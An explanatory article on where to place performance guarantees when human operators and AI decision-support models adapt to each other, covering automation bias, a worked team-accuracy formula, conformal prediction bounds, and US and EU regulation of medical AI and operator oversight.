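# Where to locate guarantees when humans and models adapt to each other

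## How operators and models change each other, and what a guarantee has to say

A decision-support model is a computer program that recommends an answer to a person who makes the decision. Doctors use such models to read scans, judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and drivers supervise cars that do part of the steering. Before release, someone tests the model and records how often it is right. After release, users learn when to follow the model and when to ignore it, and the developer often retrains it on their decisions. A year later, both the users and the model may differ from those in the test, and it is not obvious how far the test result still applies.

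*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co" sometimes means "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". Here, "co-adaptation" means mutual adaptation, in which the operator adjusts to the model while the developer adjusts the model to the operator. The operator is whoever sees the model's output and makes or approves the decision. The operator and model together are the team, which is measured by the decisions that result.

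### The loop, step by step

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans for signs of cancer. The loop has five steps.

1. The model marks a scan "suspicious" or "clear".
2. A radiologist, the reader, looks at the scan and the mark and decides whether to call the patient back.
3. The hospital stores the reader's decision as the label for that scan, meaning the answer a future model should give.
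4. The developer trains the next version on the stored labels.
5. The reader works with the new version, finds out where it does well and badly, and follows it more or less often as a result.

Then the next scan arrives, and both the reader and the model have changed.

The phrase "human in the loop" usually means much less than this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a person who keeps the power to override the model's recommendations, which covers only the first two steps. *Humanwashing* (2026) considers a loop genuine when human feedback goes back into the machine's learning. On that view, a hospital tool that never learns from its readers has no loop, even though a human is involved.

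A locked model stays the same after approval until the developer releases a new version, but its readers still get used to it, so half of the change happens anyway. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a cycle in which a case comes in, the model suggests an action, the person decides, and a reward or penalty follows. Over many rounds, the person learns when to trust the suggestions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people also learn in this way how far to trust the confidence levels an AI system displays. Case by case, participants revised both their general trust in the system and the weight they gave to its stated confidence, and they learned more from some kinds of error than from others.

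Such learning needs feedback, which hospital readers get unevenly. A biopsy may show within weeks whether a reader was right to call a patient back, but a reader who wrongly sends a patient home may not find out for a year. Laboratory studies rarely provide this feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 experiments on human–AI decisions, of which only 6 told participants how their decisions had turned out.

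Storing labels is the easiest step to overlook because it looks like record-keeping. But the reader saw the model's mark before deciding, so if the mark was wrong and the reader accepted it, the hospital has filed the model's error as a human judgement. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* raises this possibility, noting that over-reliance on automation may also affect annotation done with an algorithm's help. Repeated retraining might remove such errors, or it might reach a stable point that keeps them. At a stable point, further retraining no longer changes the model's performance, whether good or bad.

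When the new version arrives, readers may assume it is better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent in a small grid game over five rounds. After each round, a program picked the replacement agent that best fitted the corrections. In the group that received every replacement automatically, only 65% of the replacements improved play across the full set of game boards. Other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. When the replacement was worse, people who watched both agents on the board they had just corrected chose the better one 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched a board that brought out the difference. All participants had been warned that updates can do harm. They were not experts and the stakes were a small bonus, so the percentages are weak evidence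 about radiologists, but the difficulty of judging whether feedback helped from the case it was given on is likely to carry over.

Few studies have documented people and AI systems adapting to each other over time. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) distinguishes a fast loop, in which the system observes and intervenes, from a slow loop, in which the system and people adapt in response to outcomes. Of the 50 works it reviewed, 7 documented adaptation in both directions and 11 followed people beyond a single episode.

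### Ways of relying badly

Reliance is how often the operator adopts the model's output. It should be counted separately for right and wrong outputs, because the same habit can help or harm depending on whether the output is right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

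Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a bad recommendation. For example, the reader calls back a healthy patient because the tool marked the scan suspicious. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. Omissions may be the larger worry for a hospital, since *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

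Complacency is a failure to check a system that has usually been reliable. According to the same article, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when their system has generally worked, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Researchers disagree about whether complacency differs from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) more usefully distinguishes a weak bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong one, in which the operator knows of it and follows the machine anyway. A reader who does not open last year's scan shows the weak form, which the article likens to complacency. A reader who opens it, sees that it contradicts the mark, and still accepts the mark shows the strong form. Showing the reader more evidence could help with the weak form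 but would do little for the strong one.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, found automation complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Disuse, the opposite fault, is ignoring good advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, identify false alarms as a common cause, and these multiply when designers forget how rare the condition being detected is. If 5 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and a tool flags all 5 along with 5% of the healthy scans, about 50 of its roughly 55 alarms will be false. A scan reader who starts to skip the alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but will sooner or later skip a real one.

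All of these definitions assume access to ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of both the model and the operator who used it. A biopsy can supply ground truth. The label in the hospital's records isn't independent, because the reader who assigned it had seen the mark. However, patients whom the team sent home rarely get a biopsy, and the missed cancers are among those patients.

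### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a stated bound on how a system will perform, with the conditions under which it holds and a party responsible for it. For example, the manufacturer of the hospital's tool might accept responsibility for a guarantee that version 3 of the software will miss no more than 8% of cancers on adult scans from listed scanner types. The bound makes the guarantee more than reassurance, and naming a responsible party means someone has to act if the tool doesn't meet it.

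Co-adaptation can undermine a guarantee by breaking the conditions it depends on. Some conditions, such as the scanner type, are easy to write down and check. Others go unstated because nobody thought of them as conditions, such as readers continuing to check the tool as carefully as they did during the trial. Retraining the model can also break a condition. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) build systems that learn from human reviewers, and they point out in *Careful Judge* that such learning changes the model and can invalidate safety limits its designers calibrated earlier.

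There are four things one could certify:

- The model: a bound on the errors in its output, whoever reads it.
- The operator: a bound on how well a person decides with the tool, including on cases where the tool is wrong.
- The team: a bound on the errors in the final decisions.
- The process of updating and monitoring: a commitment about what the developer and the hospital will test, watch and reverse as the other three change.

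### Team accuracy, worked through

How much can reliance change before anyone notices? A little algebra gives an idea. Schoeffer and colleagues split a team's correct decisions into those where the operator rightly followed the model and those where the operator rightly overrode it. The following formula builds on that split:

Team accuracy = a[r1 + (1 − r1)h1] + (1 − a)(1 − r0)h0

Here a is the model's accuracy. The reader adopts the model's mark with probability r1 when it is right and r0 when it is wrong. A reader who does not adopt the mark judges the scan unaided, and is correct with probability h1 when the model is right and h0 when it is wrong. The first part of the formula covers scans the model marks correctly, where the reader can succeed by adopting the mark or by reaching the same answer alone. The second part covers scans the model marks incorrectly, where the reader has to set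 the mark aside and read the scan correctly. The product (1 − r0)h0 is the catch rate, the share of the model's errors for which the reader still decides correctly.

Let a = 0.9, h1 = 0.85 and h0 = 0.6, assuming that scans the model gets wrong are also harder for people. The table compares a careful reader with a reliant one, who could be the same person a year later. The numbers are all illustrative, and none come from a real hospital.

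| | Careful reader | Reliant reader |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts right marks (r1) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Adopts wrong marks (r0) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Team accuracy, model at 90% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Catch rate | 42% | 6% |
| Override rate | about 8% | about 1% |
| Team accuracy, model at 80% | 84.8% | 80.6% |

When the model is 90% accurate, the two teams' accuracy differs by about two scans in a thousand, too little for an ordinary audit to detect. The reliant reader gains 3.4 percentage points by accepting more right marks and loses 3.6 by catching fewer wrong ones. Because these nearly cancel, the sharp drop in the catch rate barely affects team accuracy until an update lowers the model's accuracy to 80%. The reliant team's accuracy then falls by more than nine points and the careful team's by about five. Steady team accuracy can therefore hide a change in reliance that matters only when the model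 changes.

The 80% row makes the simplifying assumption that h1 and h0 stay fixed. If the new errors fell on scans that the reader finds easy, the careful team would do better still, at roughly 86.6%, but the reliant team would barely change, at 80.9%, because its reader seldom uses their own skill.

The reliant team is the better one when model accuracy is above about 90.6%, and at 95% it would lead by 94.6% to 92.8%. Heavy reliance is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but its advantage depends on the model staying accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, that readers can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. In the formula, this means r1 = 1 and r0 = 0, which would bring this team's accuracy to 96%.

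The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, does fall visibly, from about 8% to 1%. The rate alone cannot show whether this is good news, though a hospital could take it as a sign that the tool has earned its readers' confidence. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case. If a model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, the team's accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

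The stored labels, which the model's next version would train on, don't help either. If the hospital scored the model against the reliant reader's decisions, the model would appear to be 98.7% accurate when its true accuracy is 90%. Each reader gets about a tenth of the labels wrong, but about 59% of the careful reader's errors repeat the model's mistakes, compared with 93% of the reliant reader's.

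Measuring r1 and r0 directly is hard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's initial decision and the advice agree, since the person may have followed the advice or had the same view. One remedy is to make readers commit to an answer before they see the mark, but Schoeffer and colleagues object that much real work includes no such step and that a first answer may anchor the second. The catch rate is easier to measure, though it requires scans with known ground truth on which the model was wrong. The example tool would be wrong on 50 of 500 verified scans. The careful reader would catch 21 of those errors and the reliant reader 3, a gap large enough to detect even in so small a sample.

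A team can also do worse after its model improves. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose tool predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy, and who has learned over a year to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with paid online workers, who judged 150 objects with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of errors, teams did worse than they would have with the old adviser, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it.

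In the formula, such an update raises both a and r0. Suppose the hospital's model improves from 90% to 92% accuracy, but its remaining errors now fall on scans that the careful reader has learned to accept with little scrutiny, so r0 jumps from 0.3 to 0.9. Team accuracy drops from 90.2% to 88.3%. A guarantee that bounded only the model's error rate would still hold, and by a wider margin than before.

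## The case for certifying the model

There is a strong practical case for certifying the model, even though a limit on its errors can hold while the team gets worse. The model is much easier to test and control than the people who use it.

The developer of the hospital's scan-reading tool can run version 3 on the same 10,000 stored scans tonight and again next month. If the results differ, the software must have changed, because the scans have not. Radiologists cannot repeat a test this way because they remember difficult scans, get tired, and take more care when they know someone is watching. The developer can also freeze the tool, but nobody can stop radiologists from learning. If version 3 is found to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it from every hospital, though the habits radiologists formed while using it will remain. One company is also responsible for the tool, while the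 radiologists who use it work for many employers and change jobs.

### Product approval in the United States

The US approves medical devices in roughly this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. To sell a device in that class, the maker usually has to show that its intended use, technology and test performance are "substantially equivalent" to those of a device already on the market. High-risk devices need clinical evidence of their own. Makers must also register their devices, follow quality rules and report adverse events, so a named company remains responsible after the sale.

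The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change it generally has to apply again, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already approved. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

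In April 2026 the FDA rejected a proposal to relax this system. The radiology company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt several kinds of image-reading software from review before sale, under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused partly because it learns little from clearing one device about the same maker's next one. In one category of diagnostic software, the agency had paused its review of every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market.

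The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA replied that radiologists often cannot know the true state of a disease before a misdiagnosis happens. On a screening mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to tell whether the software's alarm was right. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's other reasons. If radiologists can't be relied on to catch the software's errors, it makes sense to look for those errors before release.

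This kind of approval is in one respect weaker than a guarantee, because showing that a tool is equivalent to an older one doesn't set a limit on how many cancers it will miss. But a regulator could demand such a limit, and a locked model would make it easier to test.

### What a locked model buys

MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, explains that a locked algorithm always produces the same output from the same input. Evidence about it therefore accumulates. If a hospital verifies 500 scans this year and 500 next year, it has 1,000 results for one product. If the model had changed in between, the hospital would have 500 results for each of two different products.

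Locking also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If the hospital's team starts missing more cancers, the developer can rerun the original test. If the tool performs as before, the cause probably lies with the readers, the patients or the equipment. Locking also stops readers' mistakes from feeding back into the tool as training labels, at least until the next release.

In the earlier worked example, heavy reliance did little harm until an update lowered the model's accuracy. Locking the model rules out such an update, so it offers some protection against the harm from over-reliance, though it doesn't stop people from relying on the model too much.

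However, a locked model's error rate can change if the mix of patients changes. Suppose the tool misses 4% of large tumours and 20% of small ones. If a quarter of the hospital's cancers are small, it misses 8% overall, just within the manufacturer's limit. If earlier screening raises the share of small tumours to half, the same model misses 12%. A limit on the model's errors also does not show how many of them reach the patient.

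### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the operator

In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) offer a way to account for the operator without predicting what the operator will do. Their method uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers, such as "infection or scarring", that should include the right one.

The standard way to build these lists is conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Say a developer has 999 past scans with known answers. Each scan's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 900th as a threshold. For a new scan, the list includes every answer that scores at or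 below the threshold. On average, at least 90% of such lists will contain the right answer.

That result depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Co-adaptation breaks this condition. The earlier paper *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes how people may learn which cases the AI handles well and change their proposals to suit. The old cases then come from a time when people behaved differently.

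One response is to make assumptions about the person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) assumes that both the model and the human are calibrated, meaning that, within groups of similar cases, the probabilities they give to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. But after a year of working with a tool, a person might no longer be calibrated. Noorani and colleagues instead treat the person as a black box and correct the AI's lists as results come in.

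Suppose the hospital's tool is a version that lists possible diagnoses. For each patient, the reader proposes one or more diagnoses and the AI replies with its own list. They can also exchange messages and revise their lists over several rounds, until the reader decides to stop. The hospital then learns the right answer. The AI's lists have to meet two requirements:

- **Avoiding counterfactual harm.** If the reader's list contains the right answer, the AI's list should contain it too. An AI that leaves it out may talk the reader out of a correct judgement.
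- **Complementarity.** If the reader's list lacks the right answer, the AI's list should supply it. Elsewhere, "complementarity" usually means that a team does better than either the person or the model alone, which is a stronger claim.

Users can adjust when each requirement applies. For example, a hospital might count harm if the reader held the right answer in any round, or only if the reader held it for two rounds in a row.

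The AI gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a less plausible answer. It keeps an answer from the reader's list if the score is no higher than a threshold, τ, and uses a separate threshold for answers that the reader did not propose. After each case, the program updates τ as follows:

next τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

Here E is 1 if the AI left out a right answer that the reader held, and 0 otherwise. The target error rate is ε, and the step size η controls how far the threshold moves. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.095, so the AI keeps more of the reader's answers. Each case without an error lowers it by 0.005, so 19 such cases offset one error. The threshold for adding answers follows the same rule with its own target.

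If both thresholds start at zero, the average error over T cases satisfies this bound:

average error ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

For ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the extra term is 1.1/100, or 1.1 percentage points, so the bound is 6.1%, or at most 61 errors in 1,000 cases. The target allows 50 of these errors and the extra term allows 11. The allowance of 11 stays the same however long the system runs, so the bound is 16% after 100 cases and about 5.1% after 10,000.

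No score exceeds 1, so once the threshold τ reaches 1, the AI keeps everything on the reader's list and cannot make this kind of error. The threshold therefore never rises above 1 + η. Every error above the target rate raises the threshold, so the number of excess errors can't exceed (1 + η)/η, which is 11 in this example.

The bound holds however the reader behaves, even if the reader grows careless, becomes suspicious of the tool or leaves the job. It also holds if the developer replaces the model halfway through, as long as the new scores also run from 0 to 1 and the thresholds carry over. Because the reader's list on the final round either contains the right answer or lacks it, the two bounds together limit how often the AI's final list omits that answer. If both targets are 5%, this happens in at most 12.2% of 1,000 cases.

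This flexibility makes approval harder for a regulator because the system is no longer locked. The thresholds change after every case, so the same scan could produce a different list tomorrow. The regulator would have to approve the rule for changing the thresholds, not a fixed product.

### The tests

Noorani and colleagues tested the 2025 version, in which the AI responds only once, on photographs with added visual noise. At the highest noise level, the two labels that people chose most often included the right one 80% of the time. The AI's revised lists included it 90% of the time and were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels. In another test, the researchers changed the human lists partway through from two labels to three. Errors stayed close to their targets with updating thresholds but drifted away with fixed ones. This is the most direct test of whether the method still works when people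 change, although the researchers built the change into the data and no one adapted to the AI.

For the 2026 version, Noorani and colleagues first simulated medical diagnosis using artificial patient records. One language model played a physician, who saw the patient's demographics and first symptoms and kept a list of two diagnoses. A second model played the assistant and saw other clinical evidence. Average errors settled near their targets. When the researchers allowed a higher rate of harmful errors, the simulated physician abandoned more correct diagnoses, and when they made the complementarity target stricter, it recovered from more mistakes. But the researchers had told the simulated physician that the assistant's suggestions drew on evidence it lacked, and not to repeat its previous answer stubbornly, so it probably followed the assistant more readily than a real doctor would.

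They then recruited 50 people online for 1,000 interactions, 20 each. Participants saw an image full of shapes for one second and estimated how many were of one kind, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant working from a degraded copy of the image gave its own list. Participants looked again for half a second, revised their range, saw a second list from the assistant and gave a final answer. They took part one at a time, and the thresholds carried over from each person to the next.

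The researchers compared three settings, two with a 5% target for harmful errors and one with a 30% target. In one of the 5% settings, people who started with the right answer abandoned it in 35.3% of trials with a harmful error and 5.1% of trials without one. In the 30% setting, people who started with the wrong answer found the right one in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it and 6.4% when it did not.

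These gaps probably overstate the AI's influence. Images that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, who would then be more likely to change their minds anyway. The counts are also small, because a 5% target over roughly 330 interactions implies about 17 harmful errors. The comparison between settings is better evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. People abandoned right answers more often when the target for harmful errors was 30% than when it was 5%.

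The study supports the claim that errors stay near their targets as different people take part. It provides much less evidence about long-term co-adaptation, since a typical participant finished in about 15 minutes.

### How far the bound reaches

The bound applies to the AI's lists, not to the decisions people make after seeing them. In the counting study, most participants failed to take the missing answer even when the AI supplied it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two imaginary users to show how much can depend on the user. An expert picks the right answer whenever it is on the list, while a guesser picks from the list at random. If every list has four answers and 95% of lists include the right one, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser about 24%. A user who drifted from the expert's behaviour towards the guesser's would do much worse,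 and the guarantee would still hold.

The bound does not limit the length of the lists either. An AI that always listed every possible diagnosis would never leave out the right one, but would be useless. The bound also does not require a good model. A model that gave every answer a score of 0.9, whatever the scan showed, would still meet a 5% target. Its threshold would settle around 0.9, and the AI would reject everything on the reader's list in about one case in twenty and accept everything in the rest. A buyer would therefore also need to see how long the lists were and how well the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

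The method also needs the ground truth after every case, which is a harder problem for hospitals. Participants in the counting study got it immediately, but hospitals learn of many missed cancers late or never. Using the reader's final decision instead would hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a reader suspects cancer, the AI's list leaves it out, and the reader changes the diagnosis to "clear". The hospital would record "clear" as the right answer and count no error. The program would then lower the threshold, making it more likely to reject the next reader's correct suspicion. If readers gave way as often as people did in the counting study, about a third of harmful errors would go unrecorded in this way.

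The strength of the guarantee also depends on which cases the errors are averaged over. The 2026 bound averages over all cases, including those in which the reader didn't have the right answer to lose. If readers hold the right answer in only 20% of cases, a 5% bound allows harm in a quarter of those cases. Over 1,000 cases, that is 50 of the 200 in which harm was possible, or up to 61 with the 11 extra errors. In 2025, Noorani and colleagues used a stricter measure, averaging only over the cases in which the person held the right answer. With the same settings, that bound allows about 21 errors in the 200 cases.

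Rare diseases are a problem for both versions. If 5 of 1,000 scans show cancer, an AI that rejected every cancer its readers found would make at most 5 harmful errors, far fewer than the 61 allowed by the 2026 bound or the similar number allowed by the 2025 one. Hullman and colleagues point out that average coverage can hide poor coverage of particular kinds of cases. Developers can set separate targets for groups specified in advance, but they need more data to meet them. A cancer-screening tool would need a separate target for cancers.

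Noorani and colleagues have shown that a guarantee can hold despite almost any change in the operator. But the guarantee covers only what the AI puts on its lists, and it requires feedback that many workplaces don't have.

### Removing the operator

Another way to avoid co-adaptation is to have no operator. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to a reader who always adopts the model's answer. Team accuracy then equals the model's accuracy, so a guarantee about the model is also a guarantee about the decisions.

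Medicine has moved slowly in this direction. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician having to interpret them. Trials of AI-supported screening generally keep a radiologist involved. Newer systems write reports rather than just marking scans, but the reports are still drafts. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's system, which writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same designation for a similar product. The designation does not allow a company to sell its device. As of September, The Medical Futurist found no generative AI device among those the FDA had authorised. In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it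 should evaluate and monitor such devices, which it said may bring risks that older AI devices do not.

Driverless cars are much further along. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across five US metropolitan areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

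The comparison has limits, several of which Waymo acknowledges. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo adjusted the human injury figures upwards to account for crashes that people do not report to the police. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the result does not show how the cars compare with an attentive driver in a modern car. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. There is also independent evidence, though it covers fewer miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin their rate was higher.

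Even with these limits, the large reduction in injuries is strong evidence that removing the operator can work. It isn't quite evidence about a locked model, because the miles were driven over years by a series of software versions, each of which Waymo approved separately. Applying the record to the next version means trusting the company's approval process. Removing the driver also doesn't stop other people from adapting. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always stop for them may start to cross more boldly.

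Removing the operator also removes the chance to catch an error. In the earlier example, removing either reader would reduce overall accuracy by almost nothing while the model was 90% accurate, but once the model's accuracy fell to 80%, removing the careful reader would reduce overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Readers who disagree with the model also provide an early warning that something may have changed, and an autonomous system needs another source for that warning.

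Much of the evidence about how safely self-driving cars operate comes from crashes. Crashes are hard to miss, and US rules require Waymo to report every one that involves an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Missed cancers are much harder to count. A hospital using software that reads scans on its own could ask radiologists to recheck some of the scans the software had cleared. But if 5 in 1,000 scans show cancer and the software misses 8% of those, the radiologists would have to reread nearly 10,000 cleared scans to find about four missed cancers. Without such checks, the hospital might learn that the software had become less accurate only when patients came back with symptoms.

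## The case for certifying the operator

A model does not receive all the information that determines whether its recommendation is right. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, give the example of software that plans hospital discharges. It might recommend home physiotherapy for a patient who cannot yet walk on level ground, and the medical record might support that. But the record does not mention that the patient's building has stairs at the entrance and inside. A nurse who has talked to the patient may know about them. Testing the software on stored records would not expose the problem, because those records lack the same information.

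The operator can also refuse a recommendation that doesn't fit the patient, and others can hold them to account for that decision. A hospital can ask a radiologist to explain the decision, a medical board can suspend their licence, and a court can make them pay damages. The manufacturer answers for how its tool performs across thousands of patients, which does little to help one patient find out why nobody opened last year's scan.

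Part of an operator's certificate may also stay valid when the model changes. In the earlier formula, the catch rate is (1 − r0)h0, where h0 is the reader's own skill on scans that the model gets wrong and r0 is how often the reader adopts a wrong mark. The skill h0 comes from years of training and mostly carries over to new software, and a medical licence is already some evidence of it. But r0 depends on the tool and on the reader's history with it, and an ordinary licensing exam does not measure it. Certifying the operator of a decision-support model therefore mostly means measuring r0 and keeping it low.

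### Laws that rely on the operator

US law lets developers sell some decision-support software without FDA review if clinicians can check its reasoning for themselves. In January, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explained the four conditions for this exemption. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces
- work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
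- support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The hospital's scan-reading tool fails the first condition, so the FDA reviews it. If software drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, the agency intends to leave it alone, but would regulate the same software if it analysed the scan itself. The FDA also considers urgency. It does not plan to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight and smoking history, but the rules would apply if the program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. Clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and automation bias increases in such situations,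 according to the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. These measures help users check the software's recommendations, but they don't show that users do so. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it sets no minimum for how often users must catch errors. A program whose users accept 90% of its wrong recommendations could qualify as easily as one whose users accept 30%.

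Janhonen and colleagues argue that some tools are too complex for anyone to check within a reasonable time in clinical practice. Such a tool in effect replaces the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support, and makes it impossible to assign responsibility for the result.

The EU's AI Act goes further by setting out what organisations owe the people who oversee an AI system. It calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". The table summarises three of its rules, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* and in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act's opening chapter. The dates come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

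| Rule | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers must support their staff in learning about AI | Since February 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | From December 2027 for listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
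| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

Of these three, only the literacy duty applies as of December 2026. The EU postponed the others this year through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Medical devices are among the regulated products, so a hospital's scan reader would fall under the later date. Even then, the Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law gives equal protection.

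The amendments also weakened the literacy duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy but now only have to support its development. Under the new text, they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A hospital could comply by running a course, without showing what its radiologists had learned.

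Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not achieve much. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI advice improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with automation bias. Every clinician interviewed denied having been misled. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they examine how hard an awareness requirement will be to enforce. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that oversight becomes harder as systems improve, because people trust accurate systems more.

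Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm each match made by a system that identifies people from biometric data, such as faces, before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and migration. How much the second person adds depends on how careful both are. If their mistakes were independent and each would accept a wrong match 30% of the time, both would accept it 9% of the time, but if each would accept it 90% of the time, that figure would rise to 81%.

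### Licences for a particular machine

Aviation regulators require an airline captain to hold a type rating as well as a licence. The rating qualifies the captain to fly one type of aircraft or a group of closely related ones. In Europe it lasts a year, and the pilot has to pass another check to renew it. Examiners use simulators to see how pilots cope with engine failures and other emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air.

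A hospital could do something similar by qualifying its radiologists to use version 3 of a scan-reading model. When version 4 arrived, the hospital would have to decide whether the qualification still counted. If the update moved the model's errors to scans that the careful reader had learned to accept, as in the earlier example, that reader's catch rate would fall from 42% to 6%, even though the reader's habits had not changed since the test.

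Whoever certifies operators has to decide which changes to the machine call for a new test. Manufacturers have a reason to argue that few do, because retraining costs their customers money. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such decisions can go wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Regulators let pilots qualified on the previous 737 move to the MAX without a simulator session, after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator required simulator training before flights resumed.

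Outside aviation, operator certification is mostly a recommendation. myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4* reproduces part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It suggests that organisations define the skills operators need, develop procedures to certify them for particular uses of an AI system, and test the system with operators in conditions similar to real work. Each organisation must decide what counts as proficient.

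### Monitoring operators at work

A yearly check does not show how operators behave day to day. Carmakers try to track this with driver monitoring, which uses cameras or sensors to judge whether the driver is paying attention. Since July 2026 the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

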